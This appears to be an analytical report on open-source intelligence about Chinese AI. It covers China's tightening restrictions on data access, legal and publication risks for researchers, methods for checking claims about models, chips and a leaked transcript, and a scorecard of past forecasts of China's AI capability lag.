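Chinese authorities and companies have gradually cut foreign access since 2021. *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (Zhu and Xie, 2023) dates the restrictions on commercial databases, and *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) dates those on government websites. The first entry in the table comes from Defense News (2021) and the last from *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024).

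| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | Several military accounts on the social network Weibo and a forum's discussions of the PLA close |
| September 2022 | Rules on data exports take effect, and Wind, a financial data provider, starts withholding company ownership records from foreign customers |
| October 2022 | Anhui province's government websites start consistently blocking foreign visitors |
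| By spring 2023 | The company databases Qichacha and Tianyancha stop serving users outside mainland China |
| 1 April 2023 | CNKI, the main academic database, withdraws theses, conference papers and statistics from foreign subscribers |
| September 2023 | The Supreme People's Court starts consistently blocking foreign visitors to its Chinese-language site |
| 2024 | CNKI restores some access, but some security journals stay closed |

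CNKI holds an estimated 90% or more of the scholarly work published in China, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). Losing access to its theses makes researchers' careers harder to trace.

The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reports that Qichacha, a Chinese company database, began asking users for a Chinese phone number. Chinese phone companies link each number to the holder's identity card. Many foreigners therefore probably learned of DeepSeek's new investors in November 2026 from Chinese journalists with access to the company register, and had to rely on the details those journalists chose to report.

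Procurement records have been harder to close off. A 2023 Wall Street Journal article, excerpted in beSpacific's *China Locks Information on the Country Inside a Black Box*, lists them among the restricted databases. Yet *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) analysed more than 3,800 of them, and The Wire China reports that the records run to 2025.

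In November 2025, Brussee tried to open all 13,508 Chinese government websites from 14 locations. From Shanghai, 91.3% worked, but only 46.7% did from the Netherlands. About a tenth of the sites deliberately blocked foreign visitors, either with a "403 Forbidden" error or with addresses that computers outside China couldn't look up. Most of the other failures were time-outs, probably caused by poor connections into China. An analyst who can't open a page should try again from Hong Kong, where 66.4% of the sites worked, before concluding that it is deliberately blocked.

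Local officials decide how to secure their own websites. Inspectors can fail a site for leaking secrets but don't test whether it opens abroad, so officials have more reason to block foreign visitors than to admit them. The amount of blocking varies by province. Anhui, the home of iFlytek, blocks foreign visitors from at least 51 of its provincial government's sites, while most provinces block far fewer.

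The Chinese government never publishes some of its policy documents. MERICS's *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* estimated how many from gaps in the serial numbers on State Council policy documents. By this count, the State Council published 88% of its documents in 2015 and 68% in 2022. Analysts can sometimes learn the subject of an unpublished document from later ones that cite its title. The science ministry also kept secret its five-year plan for innovation, which was due out in 2022.

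New sources have opened as others closed. When Trivium China introduced its own dataset of registered AI tools in April 2025, it wrote that the availability of good data on Chinese technology was at an all-time low.

### Do foreign reports make tenders disappear?

There seems to be no documented case of a Chinese buyer removing an AI tender because a foreign report had cited it. The closest parallel is in Xinjiang, where researchers found procurement notices for re-education camps, some with the camp's address. The anthropologist Darren Byler, quoted in Bellingcat's *The Challenges of Conducting Open Source Research on China* (2023), said documents about the camps were available until about 2019 but almost all had since disappeared.

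The PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are also offline, but that alone doesn't show why. Many Chinese web pages disappear for routine technical reasons. MERICS checked 3,863 links to official documents from 2021 and found that 22% no longer worked in July 2023, mostly because of site updates or faulty websites. Only about 2% of cases involved a working site that had dropped the document.

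Suppose a report cites 20 tenders, and five have disappeared two years later. At MERICS's rate, four or five would have disappeared anyway. If 15 had disappeared while uncited tenders from the same buyers stayed online, deliberate removal would be the more likely explanation. To make this comparison, the analyst has to save a list of uncited tenders before publishing.

### Legal risk

China revised its counter-espionage law in April 2023, and the changes took effect on 1 July. Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023) covers stealing, "spying out", or illegally buying or providing any document or data "related to national security or interests", but the law does not define those interests. The article applies even to foreigners with no connection to a spy agency. The US government's counterintelligence centre, NCSC (2023),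 warned that the law could create legal risks for researchers. The political scientist Victor Shih told The China Project that even using publicly available information could count as a violation.

Shih reads Article 4 broadly, since its text requires theft, spying or an illegal transaction. But the article makes no exception for public material, so researchers can't rely on a narrower reading. Some workarounds are riskier than opening a web page. Vendors on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, have sold material from the closed databases, and prosecutors could treat buying it as illegal. If the purchase were illegal, the material would also fall outside OSINT. MERICS thought the revised law appeared to target organisations that find creative workarounds.

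People in China face most of the danger. An analyst in Washington risks little by reading a tender, but could put a colleague or relative in Beijing at serious risk. In March 2023 officials raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five local employees. In April police questioned staff at the consultancy Bain in Shanghai. Both events came before the revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect, so it can't have been the legal basis for either, but it added to the pressure on research firms. The law lets state security officers inspect suspects' electronic devices and have them stopped from leaving the country.

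### Whether to publish

Publishing a finding may lead China to restrict the source behind it. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Bloomberg, that Beijing had restricted data partly because of studies by CSET and the Center for a New American Security. The studies included CSET's "Silicon Twist", which used thousands of purchasing records to examine the Chinese military's access to American AI chips. CSET said it didn't know what had triggered the restrictions.

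The dates suggest that such studies strengthened a trend that had already begun. The military forums closed in 2021, more than a year before "Silicon Twist" appeared in June 2022. Brussee also cites a 2018 article on the website of China's state secrets administration that described foreign open-source intelligence as a risk. The rules on data exports came out in July 2022, probably too soon after the report for it to have influenced them much. It may have had more effect on how strictly officials applied them.

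Researchers disagree about how open to be about their sources and methods. Victor, a former China analyst at the Pentagon, writes that fellow specialists criticised two think tanks in 2023 for citing sources that Beijing then restricted. Mark Witzke of the research firm Rhodium Group told The China Project that researchers shouldn't hold back, because someone will eventually use any open data. Jessica Batke of ChinaFile told Bellingcat that openness about methods endangers access, but she also said there was "no good answer".

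The think tanks CSET and CNAS both blamed Beijing for restricting access to data. CSET staff argued in TIME that the restrictions would strengthen analysts with one-sided views, and CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) warned of a greater risk of miscalculation. Both organisations have a stake in the argument because they need Chinese data for their work, but it is plausible. Officials who can't check how many chips China has may plan for the worst case.

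Many researchers publish their findings but withhold some details that would lead others to the source. Brussee released the full list of websites but shares the results for particular sites only on request. CSET left references to individual documents out of its study of PLA requests, so readers can't check the quotations. A reasonable compromise is to store copies with a second institution and let an outside reviewer compare the quotations with the originals before publication.

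Victor suggests that intelligence agencies should protect fragile public sources much as they protect secret ones. This could work for a government that writes mainly for its own officials, but it would leave everyone else with claims they can't verify.

The risk of losing access depends on the source. China can take down a procurement notice, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or stop a foreign satellite from photographing a data centre. Analysts should be most careful with irreplaceable sources that China can close.

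### Models that stay inside the company

In spring 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its own services, and Zhipu announced GLM-5-Turbo as a closed model. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the change to the companies' need to make money. According to Hwang, Alibaba had already kept its first trillion-parameter model closed in September 2025. Its later Qwen3.7-Max was also closed, though *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that smaller, less capable Qwen3.6 models remained free to download.

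Chinese developers have only partly moved away from open models. In *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, Shao and Graylin (2026) count Zhipu's GLM-5.2 among China's open models, and Alibaba made Qwen 3.8 open in August.

When a model is closed, outsiders cannot count its parameters, so they lack one input to the standard formula for estimating training compute. They also have to run private tests through the developer's service. This reveals the questions to the developer, which could train its next model on them. Price and speed are rough clues to a model's size, but the developer may be subsidising the price or using faster chips.

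Even a company that openly releases its best models usually has better ones in development, and the gap can be large. The preview version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 12.8 on DeepSWE, a test of coding agents, and the official version scored 62.7, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*. DeepSeek also updated the smaller V4 Flash on 31 July. Cunningham reports that the gains came from more post-training, with no change in the model's design or size since April.

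An analyst who tested the V4 Pro preview in July could have badly underestimated the model DeepSeek was about to release. The scores don't show when in the preceding months the model improved.

Unreleased models also affect the capability lag, because US companies hold models back too:

Lag in development = lag in release + months the US developer waits − months the Chinese developer waits

Suppose a Chinese company releases a model six months after an American company releases a comparable one. If the American company waited four months before release and the Chinese company waited one, the Chinese company finished its model nine months later. If the waiting times were reversed, it finished three months later. Companies rarely reveal when they finished a model, so the gap between their best internal models could be much larger or smaller than the gap between their released ones.

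### Would outsiders notice AI speeding up research?

A developer whose AI systems do much of its research could improve its models faster without hiring more people. The best evidence of this at an American company came from internal data that Anthropic gave the independent evaluator METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

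No Chinese developer is publicly known to have given outsiders similar access, so analysts have to look for indirect signs, such as more frequent releases. Moonshot, for example, released K2.6 in April 2026, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October. But a company can call a small improvement a new version, and one that is about to sell shares has a reason to make frequent announcements. New chips or more staff can also shorten the time between models.

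Comparing staff numbers with output is no easier. DeepSeek credited far more researchers and engineers in September 2026 than in April. A company with AI systems that are capable researchers might need fewer people, or might hire more because each person could achieve more, so it is unclear whether staff numbers should rise or fall. There is also no agreed unit for a company's research output.

Automated research would also use computing power, but outsiders would struggle to tell it apart from other uses. Cunningham points out that reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model to generate answers, and so does serving customers. In a satellite image, all of these activities appear as heat. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's reported 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically process 3.1 trillion to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro. If an AI research agent used 100 million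 tokens a day, which is only an assumption, a tenth of that capacity would support 3,100 to 4,800 agents, roughly seven to ten times the 465 researchers and engineers that DeepSeek credited in September.

Chinese developers have said little publicly about using AI to do their research. Alibaba's Qwen team has demonstrated Qwen3.8-Max coding on its own for about 16 days, according to Yicai Global. The demonstration suggests the model can work for a long time on a task its developer chose, but does not show that the model speeds up Alibaba's research.

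A statement that AI writes most of a company's code would also be weak evidence. If researchers spent a third of their time coding and AI reduced that time to zero, they would finish their projects only 1.5 times as fast, because they would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

The capability lag might eventually reveal a speed-up, but it would be easy to misread. Suppose a Chinese company is six months behind and doubles its rate of progress while American companies continue as before. The lag would shrink by a month each month and disappear after six months.

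If both sides doubled their pace, the difference in ability would stay the same, but American companies would cover it in three months instead of six. The measured lag would therefore fall to three months and stay there. For the first three months, the two cases would look identical.

### Exaggeration and concealment

Companies have reasons to exaggerate to investors, customers and officials, so analysts should check whether a claim is physically possible. Cunningham did this for Meituan's claim that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model uses about 48 billion parameters per token and was trained on at least 35 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Meituan also disclosed that each chip had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out Huawei's newer chips but is consistent with its older 910B.

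Cunningham estimated that training took about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. The claim is therefore feasible, but the calculation can't prove it, because 25,000 chips could have done the same work in about twice the time.

Buyers of banned chips have an incentive to hide their purchases. WireScreen, the data company that published Costello's study, found military buyers using shell companies, new company names, rented computing power and Chinese-brand servers containing American chips. A search for "Nvidia" would miss many of these purchases.

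Technical specifications can sometimes reveal that a tender for "domestic chips" is really seeking Nvidia hardware. Live in the Future describes a Jamestown Foundation study of tenders in which Chinese universities asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory in late 2025. Nvidia's H200 has exactly that amount, and no Chinese chip in production at the time had as much. Memory size is becoming a less reliable clue, because some of Huawei's 950-series chips have up to 144 gigabytes and could meet a minimum requirement of 141. An analyst reading a tender from late 2026 would need a second clue, such as a requirement for Nvidia's software or connectors.

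### Testing a leak

The July 2026 transcript attributed to Liang Wenfeng purports to record about four hours of answers to investors' questions. A leak like this is a borderline case for OSINT, because anyone can now read it but the person who released it probably broke a promise of confidentiality. Analysts also have to judge separately whether the document is genuine and whether its contents are true, since Liang could have given investors a misleading number even if the transcript is authentic.

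The analyst should first find the earliest copy of the transcript and compare it with later ones, since anyone can insert a false figure into a real transcript. A journalist may be able to get the original recording, or ask several people at the meeting what was said without telling them what the others reported.

Technical details are easier to check from outside. As Cunningham notes, Liang refers to Huawei's 950 series, which supports DeepSeek's FP8 training format, unlike the older 910C. His four-to-one ratio of Huawei to Nvidia chips was also reasonable for serving users. These details fit a genuine transcript, but a forger with some engineering knowledge could also have got them right, so they reveal less than a serious technical mistake would have.

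The best test of a document's authenticity is whether it contains facts that were secret when it appeared and became public later. For example, a July transcript that correctly named several obscure investors who first appeared in the company register in November would be hard to explain as a forgery. Writing style is a much weaker test, because Liang's long interviews are online and a language model could imitate them.

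DeepSeek's reported pause in fundraising is also some evidence that the transcript is genuine, although a damaging forgery could disrupt a funding round too.

Suppose, again using invented numbers, that an analyst initially gives the transcript a 50% chance of being genuine. A real transcript would pass the technical checks 90% of the time and a skilled forgery 60% of the time, so passing them raises the odds from even to 1.5 to 1. If the company's reaction is four times as likely after a genuine leak as after a forgery, the odds rise to 6 to 1, or about 86%.

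If Liang's own account of his chips has a 70% chance of being roughly right, the chance that the transcript is both genuine and roughly right about the chip count is only about 60%. The direction of any error is hard to guess, because a founder seeking money might overstate his chips to show that DeepSeek could compete, or understate them to show how much it had achieved with few.

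## How forecasts of Chinese AI capability turned out

Despite these gaps in the evidence, analysts have made public predictions about Chinese AI for years, and some of them can now be checked. The eight forecasts scored here run from June 2021 to December 2025.

### The rules

A forecast counts only if it has a date, could turn out to be wrong, and concerns either what Chinese models can do or the resources and companies behind them. Underestimating Chinese developers is as much a miss as overestimating them. A prediction that runs to 2030 stays open even if it has been accurate so far. Several of the eight forecasts are partly judgements about the present, which count because later evidence could contradict them.

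These rules exclude some well-known claims. Ding (2023), in testimony to the US Senate, argued that a country's ability to spread a technology can predict its long-term growth better than its ability to invent one. This may well be right, but it is a claim about growth rather than AI capability. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a body created by Congress, suggested that China was "poised to overtake the United States" in developing new AI advances, according to the China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics. As quoted there, the claim can't be scored because it gives no date by which China would overtake the United States.

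Epoch AI supplies many of the outcomes used below, and two people there also wrote one of the forecasts.

### Claims that China was catching up

In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* called it "seemingly capable of doing everything GPT-3 can do, and more". Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, wrote that the academy had "just toppled OpenAI", but only in the number of parameters. VentureBeat took the model as a sign that many organisations could now build something like GPT-3, and mentioned similar projects in Russia, France and South Korea.

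VentureBeat's more modest reading proved the most accurate. Engadget's claim rested on little except the model's size. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) point out in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that Wu Dao 2.0 combined predictions from a series of models, which inflated its parameter count, and that the way its developers posed questions improved some of its test results. In Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding estimated that Chinese developers took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3. Since GPT-3 came out in May 2020, this means they caught up between about November 2021 and May 2022, five to eleven months later than Engadget thought.

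In August 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, concluded in *How Innovative Is China in AI?* that it was "only a matter of time" before China caught up with the United States, if not passed it. ITIF had interviewed experts, counted papers, patents and researchers, and looked at scores on SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language test.

ITIF's phrase "a matter of time" can't be checked because it sets no deadline. But ITIF also wrote that China was rapidly closing the gap, which was right. A Chinese model had taken 14 months to match GPT-4, whereas DeepSeek's R1 came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

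The SuperCLUE scores were better evidence for this than the counts. The best American model led the best Chinese one by six points in April 2024 and by four in June. But the scores predicted poorly which Chinese company would lead. Baichuan, which is not among the leaders today, tied for first among Chinese developers in April, and its next model tied for tenth overall in June.

### Estimates of the lag

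Toner, Xiao and Ding argued the opposite in June 2023, concluding that China trailed by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them that China's language models were at least two or three years behind. GPT-4 had been released that March, so a lag of two to three years meant that a Chinese model would match it between March 2025 and March 2026. One did so in May 2024, at least ten months early.

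The essay was right that China was not about to surge ahead, and most of its evidence was sound. It found 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia chips and only three that used Chinese ones. Baidu had launched its Ernie Bot with recorded examples instead of a live demonstration, and users' reviews were mediocre at best. But the essay expected such problems to hold Chinese developers back for longer than they did.

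Regulation is one example. A draft rule from April 2023 would have required developers to verify that their training data was true and accurate, which the authors thought could be a "serious headache". The final version, published that July, only required developers to take effective measures to improve the data. An analyst writing in June couldn't have known the final wording, but could have allowed for the chance that officials would soften the draft.

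By May 2025 the usual estimate of the lag was much shorter. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, put it at three to six months and thought it might keep moving within that range in the short term. The company based its estimate largely on votes by Arena's users.

The range was probably too low for the rest of 2025. Epoch's index put the lag at about eight months in December. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of six to ten months for most of the year, although the institute's tests covered hacking rather than general ability.

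However, Recorded Future missed by very little. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3 and OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8. Epoch counts scores within one point of each other as a tie, so if Qwen3-Max had scored half a point higher, Epoch would have measured the lag from the next American advance, xAI's Grok 4 in July. The lag at the end of the year would have been just under six months. Epoch's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max runs from about 140 to 153, so half a point is well within the margin of error.

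The choice of measure can matter even more. In May 2024, Arena's voters put a model from the start-up 01.AI less than three months behind the American frontier, while Epoch's index put the lag at 14 months.

Recorded Future also predicted that China was unlikely to surpass American AI by 2030, partly because China was unlikely to produce enough advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography. Both predictions remain open. If the company uses "unlikely" as US intelligence agencies do, the word means a probability of 20% to 45%, so even a Chinese lead in 2030 would not be strong evidence against its judgement.

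*Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, the study's summary, predicted that Chinese models might outperform American ones at times or in some sectors, and they already have. In June 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 led in front-end coding the following month.

### Forecasts about chips

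Law in Action's *Why China Lags Behind in Artificial Intelligence*, which seems to reprint a magazine article from the first half of 2023, judged that SMIC could probably mass-produce only chips that Taiwan's TSMC had been making by the million three or four years earlier.

SMIC was still years behind when Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro that August with a 7 nm SMIC chip, although the launch made this kind of pessimism look foolish. TSMC had been mass-producing 7 nm chips since 2018, and Recorded Future quotes Intel's chief executive at the time as putting SMIC's lag at five and a half years. The article had therefore slightly understated the lag. Anyone surprised by the phone had probably overlooked the SMIC 7 nm chips that came to light in 2022.

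Forecasts of how many AI chips Huawei would make were much worse. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000, and SemiAnalysis thought a memory shortage would limit production to 200,000 to 300,000. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) collected these estimates and used two scenarios, the higher of which was meant to be far above anything publicly reported. The table compares both scenarios with Epoch AI's later estimates.

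| | McGuire's median case | McGuire's high case | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips made in 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei AI chips made in 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Huawei's computing output in 2026 as a share of Nvidia's | Under 3% | About 4% | Under 4% |

For 2025, the deliberately extreme scenario matched Epoch's figure, which was four times the Commerce Department's. Yet McGuire's main conclusion, that Huawei would produce only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, has held up. Nvidia was so far ahead that doubling Huawei's output raised the ratio by only two or three percentage points. McGuire expected the ratio to fall to 2% in 2027 even in the high case, but it is too early to check that forecast.

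Blablová and Rahman (2025), analysts at Epoch, had reached a similar view five months earlier in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. They found that developers had trained more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models on Western hardware. Reportedly, fewer than half of the chips SMIC made worked, compared with 90% at TSMC. The analysts expected China to stay at least one hardware generation behind and to have a substantial disadvantage in scaling up AI for the rest of the decade, but said Chinese developers could still train frontier models at a higher cost.

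The forecast runs to 2030, but it looks accurate so far. Huawei's chips remain far weaker than Nvidia's. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on 50,000 Chinese chips in 2026, which fits the second half of the forecast.

A side remark in the article was less careful. Blablová and Rahman suggested that if trends continued, Chinese chips could match Western ones in memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads its own memory) as soon as the next generation. By their own figures, Nvidia's B200 had 2.5 times the bandwidth of Huawei's 910C, while Chinese chips were improving by 24% a year and others by 13%. The number of years to parity is then:

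ln(2.5) ÷ ln(1.24 ÷ 1.13) ≈ 10

A reader with a calculator could have rejected that prediction on the day it appeared.

### Predicting which companies would lead

ITIF named five leading start-ups in August 2024: Zhipu, Baichuan, Moonshot, MiniMax and 01.AI. Three of them are among today's six leading developers. That is only slightly better than chance, since five names picked at random from the 15 or so serious developers would include at least three of the six about 29% of the time.

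How good a forecast like ITIF's looks depends heavily on when it is scored. ITIF wrote detailed case studies of Zhipu and Moonshot but mentioned DeepSeek only in discussing the SuperCLUE scores. This choice looked like a serious mistake in January 2025. By July 2026 it looked shrewd, because Bloomberg Intelligence was citing Zhipu and Moonshot as evidence that China was closing the gap.

Trivium China studied the state registers and found companies crowding into basic models. In April 2025, it predicted that as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and perhaps ByteDance improved, fewer companies would compete on basic models and competition would move to applications.

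The move to applications has probably begun, since registrations of products built on existing models overtook new model filings in the summer of 2026. But the frontier shows little sign of consolidation. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported in October 2026 that a wider group of developers was increasingly matching DeepSeek's advances, and even Meituan now trains large models.

Trivium also thought it "highly possible" that another DeepSeek was hidden in the register. Moonshot, which had three entries, arguably became another DeepSeek, but it was not really hidden, since ITIF had already written a case study of it.

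The best public call on a single company was still ChinaTalk's choice of DeepSeek as the one to watch, about eight weeks before R1.

### The scorecard

| Forecast | Main evidence | Prediction | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engadget, June 2021 | Parameter count | Wu Dao 2.0 can do all that GPT-3 can | Miss: too favourable to China |
| Law in Action, 2023 | Reports on SMIC's prototypes and Chinese models' use of Nvidia chips | SMIC is three or four years behind TSMC in mass production | Near miss: slightly too favourable to China |
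| Toner, Xiao and Ding, June 2023 | Talks with researchers, chip use, regulation | Chinese models are two or three years behind | Right that the US would stay ahead; lag too long |
| ITIF, August 2024 | Papers, patents, test scores, interviews | China is rapidly closing the gap | Hit on direction; no date for catching up |
| Trivium China, April 2025 | State registers | Fewer companies will compete on basic models, more on applications | Half right so far |
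| Recorded Future, May 2025 | Users' votes, chip supply | Lag stays at three to six months; no Chinese lead by 2030 | Narrow miss for 2025; 2030 open |
| Blablová and Rahman, July 2025 | Hardware used for 130 models, factory yields | China stays a hardware generation behind until about 2030 | Open, on track |
| McGuire, December 2025 | Company roadmaps, production estimates | Huawei makes 4% of Nvidia's computing output in 2026, at most | Hit on the share; median chip count too low |

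The forecasters were best at describing inputs in broad terms, such as China's dependence on Nvidia and Huawei's small share of output. They were much less accurate about exact quantities. They were moderately good at naming companies, though nobody in the table singled out DeepSeek before it became famous. They did worst on timing.

### Did they beat a constant lag?

The simplest way to forecast timing is to assume that the lag will stay at its recent average. This takes about a minute and requires no knowledge of Chinese. The table compares this rule with the only three forecasts that allow a comparison. For 2023, the rule uses the lag for GPT-3, the only recent case. For 2024, it uses the 14 months Chinese developers took to match GPT-4.

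| Question | Constant lag | Detailed forecast | Outcome | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023: how long to match GPT-4? | 18–24 months | 24–36 months or more (Toner, Xiao and Ding) | 14 months | Constant lag |
| August 2024: how long to match the next big advance? | 14 months | Less than before, with no figure (ITIF) | About 4 months | ITIF |
| May 2025: what will the lag be at the end of 2025? | 7 months | 3–6 months (Recorded Future) | About 8 months | Constant lag, narrowly |
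| May 2025: what will it be in summer 2026? | 7 months | 3–6 months (Recorded Future) | 4–7 months | Recorded Future, narrowly |

The result is a draw, and the last two rows are close enough that a different test could reverse either. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because Epoch's seven-month average includes data from after May 2025. On the other hand, Recorded Future was forecasting the "short term", which may have meant no more than a year ahead. The comparison provides no good evidence that detailed source work improved the timing of forecasts.

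Forecasts that assume a constant lag are hard to improve on because progress has mostly been steady. scaling01, who fits trend lines to both countries' models, counts only one or two changes in the trend over about five years. The clearer one came with reasoning models in autumn 2024, when constant-lag forecasts were furthest off.

But forecasters can't use the rule to name a company or estimate how many chips Huawei will make. The rule also doesn't explain the lag, so they can't tell when the rule will stop working. Source work is more useful for those questions.

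One such change, a deliberate slowdown by American companies, may be close. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) consider how it would affect the gap. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. A constant lag implies that Chinese developers would slow down equally, which is plausible only for the derived part.

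Toner, Xiao and Ding raised the same issue in 2023, when they compared Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. The comparison implies that Chinese developers would slow down if American developers did. American developers have not slowed down since then, so that prediction remains untested.

### Where the errors came from

Engadget mistakenly treated a measure of activity as a measure of capability. The National Security Commission on AI took a similar risk by relying on shares of top-cited papers and investment in start-ups. ITIF used such counts too, but the conclusion it got right, about the gap, was also based on test scores.

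Forecasters also underestimated Chinese AI capability when they treated chip limits as a ceiling. Toner, Xiao and Ding cited China's dependence on foreign chips as one reason it would struggle to keep up. The same mistake is plainer in the forum essay's prediction that DeepSeek would fade.

Chinese developers did have less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Two months later, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which the US government's evaluator placed only about six months behind the frontier. A company with a tenth of the computing power runs fewer experiments and serves fewer customers, but it can avoid repeating many of the leader's failed experiments and learn from the leader's published methods and its models' answers. Blablová and Rahman avoided the error by forecasting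 higher costs for Chinese developers instead of a limit on what they could build.

The low estimates of Huawei's output probably had a different cause, which is that stockpiles are harder to estimate than factory production. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon inside the chips) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and Epoch's projection for 2026 allows for stockpiled and smuggled memory. The Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, may also have preferred a low number.

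Eight forecasts are too few to show how common each of these errors is. They are also not fully independent, because Ding helped write one and supplied the GPT-3 estimate used to score two.

### Forecasts missing from the list

The list leaves out private forecasts, including any warnings about DeepSeek, and many published ones that nobody remembers. People are more likely to quote an extreme forecast that was badly wrong than one that put the lag at eight months and was roughly right. The list may therefore make analysts look worse than they are, although many bad forecasts must also have been forgotten.

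None of the eight gave a numerical probability, so analysts could make future scoring fairer by publishing probabilities and deadlines. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an analyst gives a 70% chance that a Chinese model will match OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's index by the end of June 2027, about seven months after Astra's release, the score would be 0.09 if this happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so an analyst who averages more than that over many such questions has done worse than someone who gave the same answer every time.
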